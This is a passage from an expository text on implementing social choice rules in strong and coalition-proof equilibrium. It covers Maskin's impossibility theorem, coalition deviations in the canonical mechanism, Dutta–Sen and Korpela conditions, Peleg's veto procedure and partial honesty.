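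In the canonical mechanism, if the agents do not randomize, the only Nash equilibria in state S are profiles in which all three report S and a. All three gain if they jointly report T and b instead, so the mechanism has no strong equilibrium in S. Agent 2 would then be tempted to ask for d, but a profitable joint deviation rules out a strong equilibrium even if the agents would not stick to it.

The same reasoning applies to every outcome that a mechanism can produce, including those the designer intends only as rewards. Suppose she adds an outcome e to reward whistle-blowers, and in some state all agents prefer e to the outcome she wants. They can then agree to send the messages that lead to e. A strong equilibrium outcome must therefore be weakly Pareto optimal among all the outcomes the mechanism can produce.

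This seriously limits a designer whose aims conflict with those of all the agents. A regulator who wants two firms to compete may face this problem, since both would rather fix prices. If she includes a consumer among the agents, the condition may hold, because the consumer prefers competition. The two firms could still deviate as a pair, so the regulator would also have to limit what they can achieve together.

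### Why fines do not deter everyone at once

Most mechanisms with fines are designed so that nobody pays in equilibrium. This makes them attractive to honest agents, but it also lets a group avoid the fines by sending the equilibrium messages of another state.

The mechanism by Chen and colleagues cross-checks each agent's report of his own preferences against what the others say about him. In state T of the three-agent example, all reports match, the outcome is b and no agent pays. If the agents send the same messages in state S, the reports still match and nobody objects, because each agent's report of his own preferences is false too. The outcome is again b with no payments, and all three agents are better off than they would be with a. An agent could upset this plan by correcting his own report, but that would be a further deviation.

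Abreu and Matsushima's approach, which achieves the prescribed outcome only with high probability, has the same weakness. In the version with 100 reports and two answers, suppose the state is S but all the agents send the messages that would be truthful in T. They then get b with probability 99.5% and c with probability 0.5%, instead of a and d with those probabilities. Nobody pays a fine, because the reports are consistent with the answers.

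Agents 1 and 3 certainly gain, since both prefer b to a and c to d. Agent 2 exchanges a small chance of his favorite outcome, d, for an equal chance of his worst, c. No agent in that example would pay more than 10 to replace one outcome with another, so this exchange costs him at most 0.05 on average. He gains overall if getting b instead of a is worth at least slightly more than 0.05 to him. Larger fines would make no difference, because the agents' plan never triggers a fine.

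The designer could charge for b. Suppose agent 1 would pay up to 2 to have b instead of a in state S. If she charges him 3 whenever she carries out b, he no longer wants to join the others. But he also has to pay 3 in state T, where everyone reports honestly and the designer wants b, so she has replaced her original function with one that prescribes b together with a payment. If payments are part of the outcome, the new function must meet the same condition that, in each state, some agent finds the prescribed outcome at least as good as the one prescribed for any other state.

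Some settings with money satisfy the condition without such a charge. In the earlier example, where a machine sells for half its value, reporting 40 instead of 100 would save the buyer 30 but cost the seller 30. The two cannot both gain by switching to the other state's outcome, because a change in price only moves money between them.

### How two agents can leave a consensus

Even if the agents never all agree on a better outcome, a smaller group may agree on one that is better for its members. The canonical mechanism is especially vulnerable to pairs, because two agents can deviate from a consensus so that the reward-or-punish rule no longer applies.

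Suppose there are at least four agents, all of whom announce state θ, outcome f(θ) and the number 1. Agents 1 and 2 both prefer some other outcome x. They can change their messages as follows:

| | Original message | New message |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | θ, f(θ), 1 | θ, x, 2 |
| Agent 2 | θ, f(θ), 1 | θ, x, 1 |
| Every other agent | θ, f(θ), 1 | θ, f(θ), 1 |

Only n − 2 agents still send the same report, so the contest determines the outcome. Agent 1 has announced the largest number, so the designer carries out x. The same messages work in the modulo game that Maskin and Sjostrom use. The numbers sum to n + 1, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, so agent 1 wins.

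With four or more agents, the two deviators can name any state, because two matching reports are never enough for a near-consensus. With three agents, two matching reports are enough, so the deviators must avoid naming the same state together with the outcome that f prescribes for it. Otherwise, the designer will treat the third agent as a lone dissenter.

The three-agent example shows why this matters. Suppose the true state is S, everyone reports it truthfully, and agents 1 and 2 want b instead of a. They might both claim that the state is T, but this does not work:

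| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful consensus | S, a, 1 | S, a, 1 | S, a, 1 | a |
| Agents 1 and 2 report T | T, b, 1 | T, b, 1 | S, a, 1 | a |
| Agents 1 and 2 create a contest | S, b, 2 | S, b, 1 | S, a, 1 | b |

When agents 1 and 2 report T and b, the designer treats agent 3's unchanged message as a request for a. Agent 3 ranks b above a in state T, so if the others' report is true, the request cannot benefit him, and the designer grants it. In the last row, agents 1 and 2 report the same state and outcome, but f does not prescribe b in state S, so their messages do not count as a near-consensus and agent 1 wins the contest.

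Two agents can do this from any message profile. They both name x together with a state for which f prescribes something else, and one of them chooses a winning number. At most n − 2 agents can then share a report that names a state and its prescribed outcome, so neither the consensus rule nor the reward-or-punish rule applies, since both need at least n − 1. The only exception is an SCF that prescribes x in every state, in which case the designer needs no messages.

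A strategy profile of the canonical mechanism is therefore a strong equilibrium only if no two agents both prefer some other outcome. In a committee of 100, any two members who prefer the same alternative can obtain it by deviating together, even if the other 98 object.

The consequences are severe in economic settings, where the conditions for Nash implementation are often easy to meet. Suppose three agents must divide 90, and each wants as much as possible. If the designer prescribes 30 for each, two of them can use the contest to get 45 each. If she prescribes 45 each for agents 1 and 2 and nothing for agent 3, then agents 1 and 3 can agree that agent 1 gets 60 and agent 3 gets 30. Whenever one agent has a positive share, the other two can take it and split it, so the canonical mechanism has no strong equilibrium, whatever division the designer wants.

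### A cycle with no stable outcome

The same difficulty arises in voting when the agents' rankings form a cycle. Consider three agents and three outcomes:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | a | b | c |
| Agent 2 | b | c | a |
| Agent 3 | c | a | b |

If the outcome is a, agents 2 and 3 both prefer c. If it is b, agents 1 and 3 both prefer a. If it is c, agents 1 and 2 both prefer b. In the canonical mechanism, any two agents can obtain any outcome, so one of these pairs always has a profitable deviation. The mechanism therefore has no strong equilibrium in this state, whatever outcome the SCF selects. Checking only the coalition of all agents would not reveal the problem, because each outcome is some agent's favorite, so no alternative is better for everyone.

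The problem also arises in mechanisms without integer or modulo games. In *Voting by Simultaneous Vetoes*, Kirneva and Núñez (2021) consider the kingmaker game, in which agent 1 nominates agent 2 or agent 3 while those two each name an outcome. The designer then carries out the nominee's outcome. This game implements, in Nash equilibrium, the rule that accepts the favorites of agents 2 and 3.

But two agents acting together can break some of its equilibria. Suppose agent 1 nominates agent 3, whose favorite is a, and agents 2 and 3 both name a. No agent can gain alone, because agent 3 already has his favorite and agent 1 would get a from either nominee. If agents 1 and 2 both prefer b, however, they can get it by having agent 1 nominate agent 2 and agent 2 name b.

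With the cyclic rankings above, a similar move upsets every Nash equilibrium of the kingmaker game. If agent 1 nominates agent 2, the equilibrium outcome must be b, agent 2's favorite. Agents 1 and 3 both prefer a, which they can obtain if agent 1 nominates agent 3 and agent 3 names a. If agent 1 nominates agent 3, the equilibrium outcome must be c, agent 3's favorite. Agents 1 and 2 both prefer b, which they can obtain if agent 1 nominates agent 2 and agent 2 names b.

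### Maskin's impossibility theorem

In his 1978 paper, Maskin showed that if there are at least three outcomes and agents may have any preferences, no mechanism can implement a rule with no veto power in strong equilibrium. A designer who wants no veto power therefore cannot avoid the cycle by choosing a mechanism that gives pairs less power. The proof below covers cases with at least three agents and at least as many outcomes as agents.

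Suppose first that there are three agents and three outcomes, and that some mechanism implements such a rule F. The mechanism must have a strong equilibrium profile m, with some outcome a, when the agents have the cyclic rankings.

1. Agents 2 and 3 both prefer c to a. Since m is a strong equilibrium, they cannot obtain c together while agent 1 keeps his message m₁. Agent 1 can therefore prevent c by sending m₁, whatever messages the other two send.
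2. Now consider a state in which agents 2 and 3 rank c first and agent 1 ranks it strictly last. No veto power requires F to accept c, because all agents but one rank it first, so some strong equilibrium must lead to c in this state.
3. From that equilibrium, agent 1 can switch to m₁. The outcome then cannot be c, so it must be something he prefers. This contradicts the assumption that the profile is an equilibrium.

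If the outcome of m is b instead of a, the same argument shows that agent 2 can block a. If the outcome is c, agent 3 can block b. To have a strong equilibrium in the cycle, the mechanism must give some agent a veto, and that veto prevents it from implementing the rule in another state.

The argument extends to any larger number of agents, as long as there are at least as many outcomes as agents. With four agents, the designer can consider the rankings a b c d, d a b c, c d a b and b c d a. For each outcome, three of the four agents prefer the same alternative, so the fourth must be able to block it. If there are more outcomes than agents, everyone can rank the extra outcomes at the bottom in the same order. Everyone then prefers some other outcome to each of the extra ones, so any agent can be the one who blocks.

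The proof uses only deviations by single agents and by groups of n − 1 agents, so it would still hold if smaller groups could not coordinate. It also covers rules that accept several outcomes, and it matters most for these rules. Maskin shows that monotonicity remains necessary under strong equilibrium. If an outcome has not fallen in anybody's ranking, any coalition that could gain by replacing it in the new state could already have gained in the old one. As under Nash equilibrium, monotonicity rules out all but dictatorial SCFs if preferences are unrestricted and the SCF can select at least three outcomes.

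Nash equilibrium is less restrictive for rules that can accept several outcomes. With at least three agents, for example, the canonical mechanism implements the rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome. This rule satisfies no veto power because no outcome can be strictly better for everyone than one that n − 1 agents rank first. But Maskin's proof shows that no mechanism can implement the same rule in strong equilibrium with three agents and three outcomes.

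### What the proof depends on

Rules that give individuals or groups a veto can be compatible with strong equilibrium, so the no-veto-power condition is not always necessary. *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory* connects strong implementation to the sets of outcomes that different coalitions can block.

Maskin states the theorem for any number of agents, but his argument has a gap when the agents outnumber the outcomes. Suppose a fourth agent joins the cycle with the same ranking as agent 1, a b c. Agent 2 would need a veto for the outcome to be b, because the other three all prefer a. Agent 3 would need a veto for it to be c, because the other three all prefer b. That leaves a. Only agents 2 and 3 prefer c to a, so choosing a implies only that agents 1 and 4 can block c together. This is consistent with no veto power, which restricts only single agents.

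Maskin tries to complete the proof by treating two of the four agents as one and applying the argument for three agents. This works only if the two cannot block an outcome together. But if the designer assigns the rankings to different agents, the previous step shows that every pair can block every outcome. The merged agent therefore has a veto, so the argument for three agents does not apply.

For larger groups, the conclusion itself can be false. One counterexample has five agents, three outcomes and a rule that rejects an outcome only if at least two agents rank it last or at least four prefer the same alternative to it. The rule satisfies no veto power because one dissenter cannot get an outcome rejected. Even if every strict ranking is possible, a designer can implement the rule in strong equilibrium with an elimination procedure that Bezalel Peleg introduced in 1978.

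Kirneva and Núñez study a related problem in which the number of voters relative to outcomes also matters. They look for mechanisms in which every Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof and every equilibrium outcome is Pareto efficient. The mechanisms may use lotteries to deter deviations. They prove that if there are at least as many outcomes as voters, some voter must be able to veto an outcome alone. With fewer outcomes, group vetoes may be enough.

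The proof also works only if the cycle is possible, and in some settings the designer can rule it out. Suppose the outcomes are tax rates, and each of three agents has a favorite rate and likes other rates less the further they lie from it in either direction. Then the middle of any three rates is nobody's worst, so the cycle can't occur, because it requires each outcome to be the worst for one agent.

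A simple mechanism now works with any number of possible rates. Each agent names a rate, and the designer sets the median of the three. If all agents name their favorites, at most one agent wants a higher rate than the median and at most one wants a lower rate, and neither can move the median in that direction alone. If the agents' messages lead to a rate above or below the median of their true favorites, two agents prefer that median and can obtain it by both naming it. The mechanism therefore implements the median rule in strong equilibrium. This rule satisfies no veto power because any favorite that two agents share is the median.

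### Majority rule over two outcomes

Maskin points out that his theorem fails when there are only two outcomes. His example has three agents with strict preferences, and the designer wants the outcome that the majority prefers. Agent 1 chooses a row, agent 2 a column and agent 3 one of two matrices. If each choice stands for a vote for a or b, the game form is an ordinary majority vote:

| | 2 votes a, 3 votes a | 2 votes b, 3 votes a | 2 votes a, 3 votes b | 2 votes b, 3 votes b |
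|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 votes a** | a | a | a | b |
| **1 votes b** | a | b | b | b |

Suppose agents 1 and 2 prefer a, and agent 3 prefers b. If everyone votes honestly, a wins. Only agent 3 wants to change the outcome, and he cannot do so alone, so honest voting is a strong equilibrium. If the votes lead to b instead, agents 1 and 2 can both vote for a and win, so no strong equilibrium leads to b. If all three agents prefer a, any two of them can likewise replace b with a.

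Maskin's proof begins with a state in which, for every outcome, at least two of the three agents prefer something else. This can't happen with only two outcomes, a and b, because it would take two agents who prefer a to b and two others who prefer b to a. In that case a majority is satisfied with the right outcome, so giving every pair the power to decide does no harm. When preferences form a cycle over three outcomes, giving pairs that power leaves no outcome stable.

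As in the earlier two-by-two example, the mechanism relies on coalitions to remove bad equilibria. If all three agents prefer a but vote for b, the result changes only if two of them switch together. The vote therefore implements majority rule in strong equilibrium but not in Nash equilibrium.

Kirneva and Núñez's mechanism does not need this coordination. In the version for three voters, each voter nominates one of the others and votes against a or b. If two voters nominate each other and vote against the same outcome, the other outcome wins. Otherwise, the designer uses a lottery. The probability of a is the share of the three nominations that went to voters who voted against b, and the remaining probability goes to b.

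Suppose again that voters 1 and 2 prefer a, but they nominate each other and both vote against a, so b wins. Voter 1 can now gain alone by voting against b. Their votes then differ, so the lottery decides, and a has a chance of at least one third because voter 2 nominated voter 1. Voters 1 and 2 also have no reason to nominate voter 3, who would use the nomination to make b more likely. In every Nash equilibrium, they nominate each other and vote against b. Voter 3 cannot change that result, and voters 1 and 2 already have the outcome they want, so no coalition can gain either.

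## Which rules can be implemented in strong equilibrium

Maskin's impossibility theorem is a reason for the designer to consider rules that let individuals or groups veto outcomes. To be implementable in strong equilibrium, such a rule must still be monotonic, and it must select only outcomes that are weakly Pareto optimal among those the mechanism can produce. These two conditions are not sufficient, because the rule that selects every weakly Pareto optimal outcome meets both but cannot be implemented with three agents, three outcomes and unrestricted preferences.

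### A status quo that anyone can keep

Maskin showed that one rule for groups with a status quo, q, such as an existing contract, can be implemented in strong equilibrium. The rule selects every weakly Pareto optimal outcome that no agent finds worse than q. To implement it, the designer asks each agent to name one outcome. If all name the same one, she carries it out. Otherwise, she keeps q.

| | Ranking |
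|---|---|
| Agent 1 | x, y, q, z |
| Agent 2 | y, x, z, q |
| Agent 3 | z, y, x, q |

In this state the rule accepts x and y but not z, because agent 1 prefers the status quo to z. Suppose all three agents name x. Agents 2 and 3 both prefer y, but as long as agent 1 names x, any change they make leads to q, which they rank last.

To prove the general result, suppose all agents name an accepted outcome a. A coalition that leaves somebody out can only bring about q, which nobody prefers to a. All agents together can bring about any outcome, but because a is weakly Pareto optimal, no other outcome is better for all of them. Everyone naming a is therefore a strong equilibrium. Conversely, every strong equilibrium outcome must be weakly Pareto optimal, because otherwise all agents would switch together to one they all prefer. No agent can find the equilibrium outcome worse than q, because any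 agent can bring about q alone.

The mechanism does not implement the rule in Nash equilibrium, because if everyone names q, no single agent can change the result, even when all of them prefer x. Maskin's earlier two-by-two example is the smallest case of the same mechanism, with a as the status quo. It shows that Hurwicz and Schmeidler's theorem for two agents does not extend to strong equilibrium, since Maskin's rule is weakly Pareto optimal but not dictatorial.

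### Why the designer cannot be more selective

Maskin proved that, if preferences are unrestricted, his rule is the only implementable one that never leaves an agent worse off than the status quo. He leaves aside outcomes that a rule never selects, which excludes trivial cases such as always keeping q. In the example, a designer therefore cannot accept only y, even though two of the three agents prefer it to x.

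Suppose a mechanism implements a rule of this kind that rejects x in the state above. Then every message profile that leads to x gives some coalition a profitable deviation. Now move q to the place just below x in every ranking:

| | New ranking |
|---|---|
| Agent 1 | x, q, y, z |
| Agent 2 | y, x, q, z |
| Agent 3 | z, y, x, q |

Each agent prefers the same outcomes to x as before, so the same coalitions upset every profile that leads to x. The rule cannot select y or z, because agent 1 now prefers q to both. It cannot select q either, because everyone prefers x. No outcome is left, although the rule must select one.

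With strict rankings, this works for any outcome x that Maskin's rule accepts and another rule leaves out. Since x is weakly Pareto optimal, every other outcome is ranked below x by at least one agent, and raising the status quo in that agent's ranking gives the agent a reason to refuse that outcome. The designer therefore has to accept every mutually beneficial compromise and cannot use the mechanism to choose among them. With three or more outcomes, no SCF can protect every agent's status quo in this way.

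### What each coalition may reach

To find all implementable rules, the designer has to keep track of what every coalition can do. Hayashi, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral strong implementation*, call the outcomes that a coalition K can bring about, while everyone else's messages stay fixed, the coalition's opportunity set. Write O_K(m) for this set at message profile m. If m leads to a, it is a strong equilibrium in state θ exactly when, for every coalition K,

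O_K(m) ⊆ ⋃_{i∈K} Lᵢ(a, θ).

The right-hand side is the union of the members' lower contour sets because a coalition deviates only if every member gains. For a single agent, the condition is the same as for Nash equilibrium. In the first table above, agent 2's lower contour set at x is {x, z, q} and agent 3's is {x, q}. At an equilibrium with outcome x, the two agents may therefore be able to reach z together, since agent 2 does not prefer it to x, but they must not be able to reach y, which both prefer to x.

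In *Implementation under strong equilibrium* (1991), Dutta and Sen used such sets to give the first complete characterization of the rules that a designer can implement. Their condition γ can be stated in terms of roles. An agent in role (a, θ) sends the message he would send in the equilibrium that leads to a in state θ. Let r assign roles, possibly different ones, to some agents and leave the others free to send any message. Let O(r) be the set of outcomes that are then still possible. A designer can implement F exactly when he can choose these sets so that the following three requirements hold.

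1. O(r) is never empty, and it gains no outcomes when more agents take on roles. If all agents take role (a, θ), it contains only a.
2. If the members of K are free and everyone else has role (a, θ), then O(r) ⊆ ⋃_{i∈K} Lᵢ(a, θ).
3. If O(r) contains an outcome x that F rejects in state θ′, some coalition K can upset it. With K's members released from their roles, the possible outcomes include one that they all prefer to x in θ′.

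Any mechanism that implements F defines such sets, so the requirements are necessary. They are also sufficient, because the designer can build a mechanism from the sets. Each agent either picks a role or raises a flag, names an outcome and announces a number. The flagged agent with the largest number gets his outcome if it belongs to O(r), where r describes the roles of the unflagged agents. Otherwise, the designer picks a fixed outcome from O(r). A coalition whose members all raise flags can obtain exactly what the sets allow.

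When all agents have role (a, θ), the third requirement is a coalitional form of Maskin monotonicity. F must accept a in θ′ if no coalition has a possible outcome that all its members prefer to a in θ′.

Maskin's impossibility theorem corresponds here to a violation of the first requirement. Suppose the rule selects a in the earlier three-agent cycle. When agent 1 plays his role from that state, agents 2 and 3 may reach only a and b, since both prefer c to a. In a second state, agents 2 and 3 rank c first and agent 1 ranks it last, so the no-veto-power condition requires the rule to select c. When agents 2 and 3 play their roles from this state, agent 1 may reach only c, since he prefers any other outcome. But if agent 1 plays his role from the first state while the other two play theirs from the second, the outcome must belong to both {a, b} and {c}, which are disjoint.

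### Simpler ways to check a rule

The designer may have to check a great many families of sets to find one that works or establish that none exists. Maskin and Sjostrom report that Sang-Chul Suh published an algorithm for checking Dutta and Sen's condition in 1995. If there are finitely many states and outcomes, the designer can check the requirements in the form above by elimination. She starts with the largest sets that the second requirement allows and deletes every outcome that violates the third. Each deletion leaves coalitions with fewer alternatives, which may cause new violations, so she repeats the process. If a set becomes empty, or a consensus loses the outcome it should produce, no mechanism implements the rule.

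Korpela (2013), in *A simple sufficient condition for strong implementation*, objected that the existing characterizations were hard to verify or applied only to comprehensive sets of preferences. His own result, as Savva (2018), in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, presents it for three or more agents, asks for three things. There must be an outcome w that every agent ranks strictly last in every state and that the rule never accepts. The rule must accept only weakly Pareto optimal outcomes. It must also satisfy what Korpela calls the axiom of sufficient reason, for all outcomes a and b and all states θ and θ′:

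if a ∈ F(θ) and Lᵢ(a, θ) ⊆ Lᵢ(b, θ′) for every agent i, then b ∈ F(θ′).

Maskin monotonicity is the special case of this axiom in which a and b are the same outcome. The axiom also compares different outcomes. If b stands at least as well in the new state as a did in the old one, then any reason for having chosen a is also a reason to choose b.

The mechanism extends the reward-or-punish rule from one dissenter to a group. Each agent reports a state and an outcome, announces a number, and may raise a flag.

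- If nobody raises a flag and all agents report the same state and an outcome that the rule accepts there, the designer carries it out.
- If some agents raise flags and all the others agree on such a report, the flagged agent with the largest number makes a request. The designer grants it if at least one flagged agent would not gain from it were the others' report true. Otherwise, she carries out the reported outcome.
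- If everyone raises a flag, the agent with the largest number chooses.
- In all other cases, the outcome is w.

Honest agents can therefore resist a group as well as an individual. Suppose the mechanism has a strong equilibrium in state θ′ in which the unflagged agents report θ and a, and the outcome is b. Each agent could have raised a flag and obtained anything in Lᵢ(a, θ), so he must find nothing in that set better than b. The axiom then requires the rule to accept b. If all agents raise flags, the outcome must be everyone's favorite, which the axiom also requires the rule to accept. The outcome w never occurs in equilibrium, because all the agents would rather switch to an accepted outcome.

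The rule that accepts every weakly Pareto optimal outcome satisfies the axiom. Suppose the rule accepts a in θ, and b in θ′ meets the axiom's condition. If everyone preferred some outcome c to b in θ′, then c would lie outside every Lᵢ(b, θ′), and so outside every Lᵢ(a, θ). Everyone would then prefer c to a in θ, which is impossible because a is weakly Pareto optimal in θ. The designer can therefore implement the rule if a suitable w exists.

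This rule cannot be implemented with three agents and three outcomes when preferences are unrestricted, so implementing it here depends on w. In the impossibility proof, agent 1 blocks c by sending his message from the cycle, and because he ranks c last, any other outcome is better for him. With w available, that message contradicts the other two agents' messages, and all three get w. He can still use the message to protect a in the cycle, but he has no reason to send it when the rule selects c.

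Some rules do not need such an elaborate mechanism. In a marriage problem, each man ranks the women and each woman ranks the men, and anyone may prefer to stay single. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be single than keep their partner, and no man and woman would both prefer each other to what they have. *Games implementing the stable rule of marriage problems in strong Nash equilibria* (Suh, 2003) showed that the designer can implement the stable rule in strong equilibrium with any mechanism in which any man and woman can form a pair whatever the others do. For example, everyone names a partner or stays single, and the designer matches those who name each other.

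An unstable matching cannot be a strong equilibrium outcome, because the dissatisfied pair would name each other. If the matching is stable and everyone names their own partner, a man can gain from a joint deviation only by matching with a new partner who has also changed her message. She must gain too, so the two would prefer each other to their original partners, which contradicts stability.

### Effectivity functions and the core

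Another approach starts from what each coalition can guarantee instead of its equilibrium messages. A coalition is effective for a set of outcomes B if its members can send messages that keep the outcome in B whatever the others do. A mechanism's effectivity function lists the sets for which each coalition is effective. An opportunity set, by contrast, contains the outcomes a coalition can reach when the others' messages are fixed.

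An outcome x is in the core in state θ if no coalition is effective for a set of outcomes that all its members prefer to x. Every strong equilibrium outcome is in the core, because if one were not, some coalition could confine the result to such a set and gain. In Maskin's status quo mechanism, each agent alone is effective for {q}, and all agents together are effective for each outcome. The core is therefore exactly the set of outcomes his rule accepts.

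Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg developed the connection between strong implementation and the core in 1982. Peleg's elimination procedure, which made the earlier five-agent counterexample possible, shows how the core works when coalitions have vetoes. The designer gives each outcome a whole-number weight so that the weights add up to one more than the number of voters. If the number of voters who rank an outcome last is at least its weight, the designer can remove that outcome, along with as many of those voters as its weight. The designer repeats this with the remaining voters and outcomes until one outcome is left.

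With five voters, three outcomes and a weight of 2 for each, coalitions have the following power:

| Size of coalition | Can confine the result to |
|---|---|
| 1 | only the full set of outcomes |
| 2 or 3 | any two outcomes |
| 4 or 5 | any single outcome |

Suppose the voters have strict rankings that form a majority cycle:

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | a, b, c |
| Voters 3 and 4 | b, c, a |
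| Voter 5 | c, a, b |

Of five voters, three prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a. If every majority could enforce its choice, no outcome would be stable. Under Peleg's procedure, two voters can veto an outcome, but it takes four to impose one. Voters 1 and 2 can exclude c, and voters 3 and 4 can exclude a. The core is b, because only voter 5 ranks b last and the three voters who prefer a to b are one short of the four they need. The procedure selects b by having the first pair remove c and then the second pair remove a.

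If everyone votes honestly, no group can gain by voting differently. Voters 1, 2 and 5 would like alternative a, but voters 3 and 4 rank it last on their ballots, which excludes it however the other three vote.

An implementable rule need not select every outcome in the core, the set of outcomes that no coalition can block. Fristrup and Keiding (1988), in *Strongly Implementable Social Choice Correspondences*, defined another solution, the supernucleus, which lies within the core and is also implementable.

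### Why exchange economies are kinder

In the canonical mechanism, two people who want more goods can always use the contest to take a third person's share. But in an economy the designer can also set the two against each other. Maskin and Sjostrom report results by Maskin and by Tomas Sjöström showing that she can doubly implement a rule in Nash and strong equilibrium in exchange economies with at least two agents. The rule must be monotonic and Pareto optimal, and it must never leave anyone with nothing.

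A modified version of the canonical mechanism shows why this is possible when there are three or more agents who always want more and care only about their own consumption. Each agent announces a state, an allocation and a number.

- If all report the same state and an allocation that the rule accepts there, the designer carries it out.
- If exactly one agent dissents, he gets the goods he asks for, provided that he would find them no better than his share under the others' report were it true. Everyone else gets nothing. If he asks for anything better, he gets nothing either.
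- In all other cases, the agent with the largest number gets the whole stock.

Suppose everyone reports the truth and an accepted allocation. A single dissenter cannot gain. If two agents deviate and create a contest, at most one of them wins, and the other loses the share he had. If there are only three agents, the two can instead send matching reports to make the third look like the dissenter, but then both deviators get nothing. The agents cannot all gain by switching to another joint report, because the original allocation is Pareto optimal. In the earlier division of 90, two agents could name a split of 45 each, but here one of them would get 90 and the other nothing.

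The mechanism has no bad Nash equilibria either, so it does not rely on coalitions to remove them. If agents disagree at all, someone with nothing can announce a larger number and take the whole stock. If everyone agrees on an allocation that the rule does not select in the true state, monotonicity implies that some agent has a reason to dissent.

The winner of the contest might promise his partner half the stock, but he has no reason to keep the promise once he owns everything and his partner has nothing to trade. Maskin and Sjostrom note that the general result holds even if a deviating group can trade goods after the mechanism has allocated them. A contract that forced the winner to share would be a greater threat to the mechanism. The designer could withhold all the goods when several agents disagree, but she would then need another way to remove bad Nash equilibria.

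According to Baliga and Brusco (2000), in *Collusion, renegotiation and implementation*, the designer in Sjöström's construction threatens to destroy all the goods unless the reports are unanimous. They object that agents who can renegotiate will not let goods go to waste. They therefore have the agents report one after another and require a strong equilibrium at every stage of the game. Renegotiation makes every final outcome Pareto efficient, so two agents can never both gain by deviating together. With two agents, the designer can therefore implement exactly the same functions as in subgame-perfect equilibrium.

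With three or more agents, smaller groups can still profit at the expense of the rest, so Baliga and Brusco impose additional conditions. For any two states, at least two agents must rank some pair of outcomes differently, even after renegotiation. They also suggest adding an outsider who receives nothing in equilibrium but can make collusion harder.

*Double implementation in Nash and strong Nash equilibria* (Suh, 1997) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for double implementation in general settings. The condition is difficult to apply directly, so *An algorithm for verifying double implementability in Nash and strong Nash equilibria* (Suh, 2002) provides a procedure for checking it.

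### Agents with a slight preference for honesty

All the results so far assume that agents care only about outcomes. Savva adds a small preference for honesty. A partially honest agent prefers to report the true state whenever doing so leads to an outcome at least as good for him as lying would, but he still lies if that gets him a better outcome.

If there are at least three agents, all of them are partially honest, and the designer knows this, the rule no longer has to be monotonic. Korpela's mechanism can then implement any rule that meets three conditions. First, some outcome must be worse for every agent than anything the rule accepts. Second, the rule must accept only weakly Pareto optimal outcomes. Third, if the rule accepts a, it must also accept any b that every agent finds at least as good as a and at least one agent finds equally good. The third condition always holds if all rankings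 are strict.

The mechanism no longer needs to reward whistle-blowers. If all agents agree on a false state, any one of them can raise a flag, report the true state and request the same outcome. The designer grants the request, so the outcome stays the same, but the agent has told the truth. The false consensus is therefore not an equilibrium, even if everyone likes its result.

The earlier function that prices a machine at half its value to the buyer is not monotonic. Suppose a mediator also knows the value and does not care about the price, and the designer can cancel the sale and fine the buyer, the seller and the mediator. If all three are partially honest, the function meets Savva's conditions. But the protection against coalitions is weak. When the price should be 50, the buyer and the mediator can jointly obtain a price of 20. The mediator has no reason to help because he gains nothing,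 but a small bribe would give him one.

Savva applies the theorem to two rules that designers cannot generally implement without partial honesty. One is the stable matching that all the men like best, in settings where nobody wants to stay single. The other is the Nash bargaining solution, which divides a good to maximize the product of the agents' gains. Partial honesty does not help implement the SCF in the three-agent example, because all three agents strictly prefer b to a in state S, and a mild preference for honesty does not outweigh that.

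### Rules that serve as their own mechanisms

In many of these mechanisms, agents report everyone's preferences and announce numbers. In self-implementation, a simpler design suggested by Peleg's procedure, each voter reports only his own ranking, and the designer picks one of the outcomes her rule accepts for the reported rankings. The rule is self-implementable in strong equilibrium if the strong equilibria of this game lead to exactly the outcomes the rule accepts for the true rankings.

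Peleg's rules have this property however the designer breaks ties. Take five voters and a weight of 2 for each outcome again, but with these true rankings:

| | True ranking |
|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2 | a, b, c |
| Voters 3 and 4 | b, a, c |
| Voter 5 | c, a, b |

Four voters rank c last, so the designer can choose which two of them to remove along with c. The rule accepts both a and b, because b wins if she removes voters 1 and 2, and a wins if she removes voters 3 and 4. Suppose she breaks ties in favor of a.

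Honest voting is not a strong equilibrium here, because voters 3 and 4 can make b win by moving a to the bottom of their ballots. The ballots then match the majority cycle in the earlier example and form a strong equilibrium, since voters 3 and 4 block a and voters 1 and 2 block c. In another strong equilibrium, voters 1 and 2 put b last while voters 3 and 4 keep c last, and a wins. Both accepted outcomes can therefore occur, but the voters have to settle among themselves who will use a veto first.

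When there are k outcomes, strict rankings and at least k − 1 voters, Peleg's rules are the only self-implementable ones if the designer's selection treats all voters alike and gives no single voter a veto. Every outcome then needs a weight of at least 2, so there must be at least 2k − 1 voters. Five voters are just enough for three outcomes, but five voters choosing among four outcomes would have to give somebody a veto or be treated unequally.

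## Counting only self-enforcing deviations: coalition-proof equilibrium

Under strong equilibrium, a coalition can block an outcome with an agreement that its own members would break. The function in the three-agent example fails because all three agents prefer b to a in state S, even though agent 2 would be tempted to abandon their joint plan and ask for d. Agents 1 and 3 have little reason to trust agent 2 unless the three can sign a contract.

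Coalition-proof equilibrium ignores plans of this kind. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) applies the concept to implementing social choice rules and to competition among a few large firms.

### The definition for one, two and three players

Bernheim and colleagues define the concept recursively, starting from the smallest games.

1. With one player, a message is coalition-proof if no other message gives him more.
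2. With two players, a profile is self-enforcing if each player's message is best against the other's, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. It is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium is strictly better for both.
3. With three players, fix one player's message and look at the two-player game that remains for the others. A profile is self-enforcing if, whichever player's message is fixed, the other two messages are coalition-proof in the remaining game. It is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing profile is strictly better for all three.

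Likewise, in larger games, a profile is self-enforcing if every smaller group's messages are coalition-proof in the game that remains when everyone else's messages are fixed. It is coalition-proof if, in addition, no other self-enforcing profile is strictly better for everyone.

Maskin's two-by-two mechanism illustrates the second step. When both agents prefer b, the mechanism has one Nash equilibrium with outcome a and another with outcome b. Only the one with outcome b is coalition-proof, so the mechanism implements its rule in coalition-proof equilibrium as well as in strong equilibrium.

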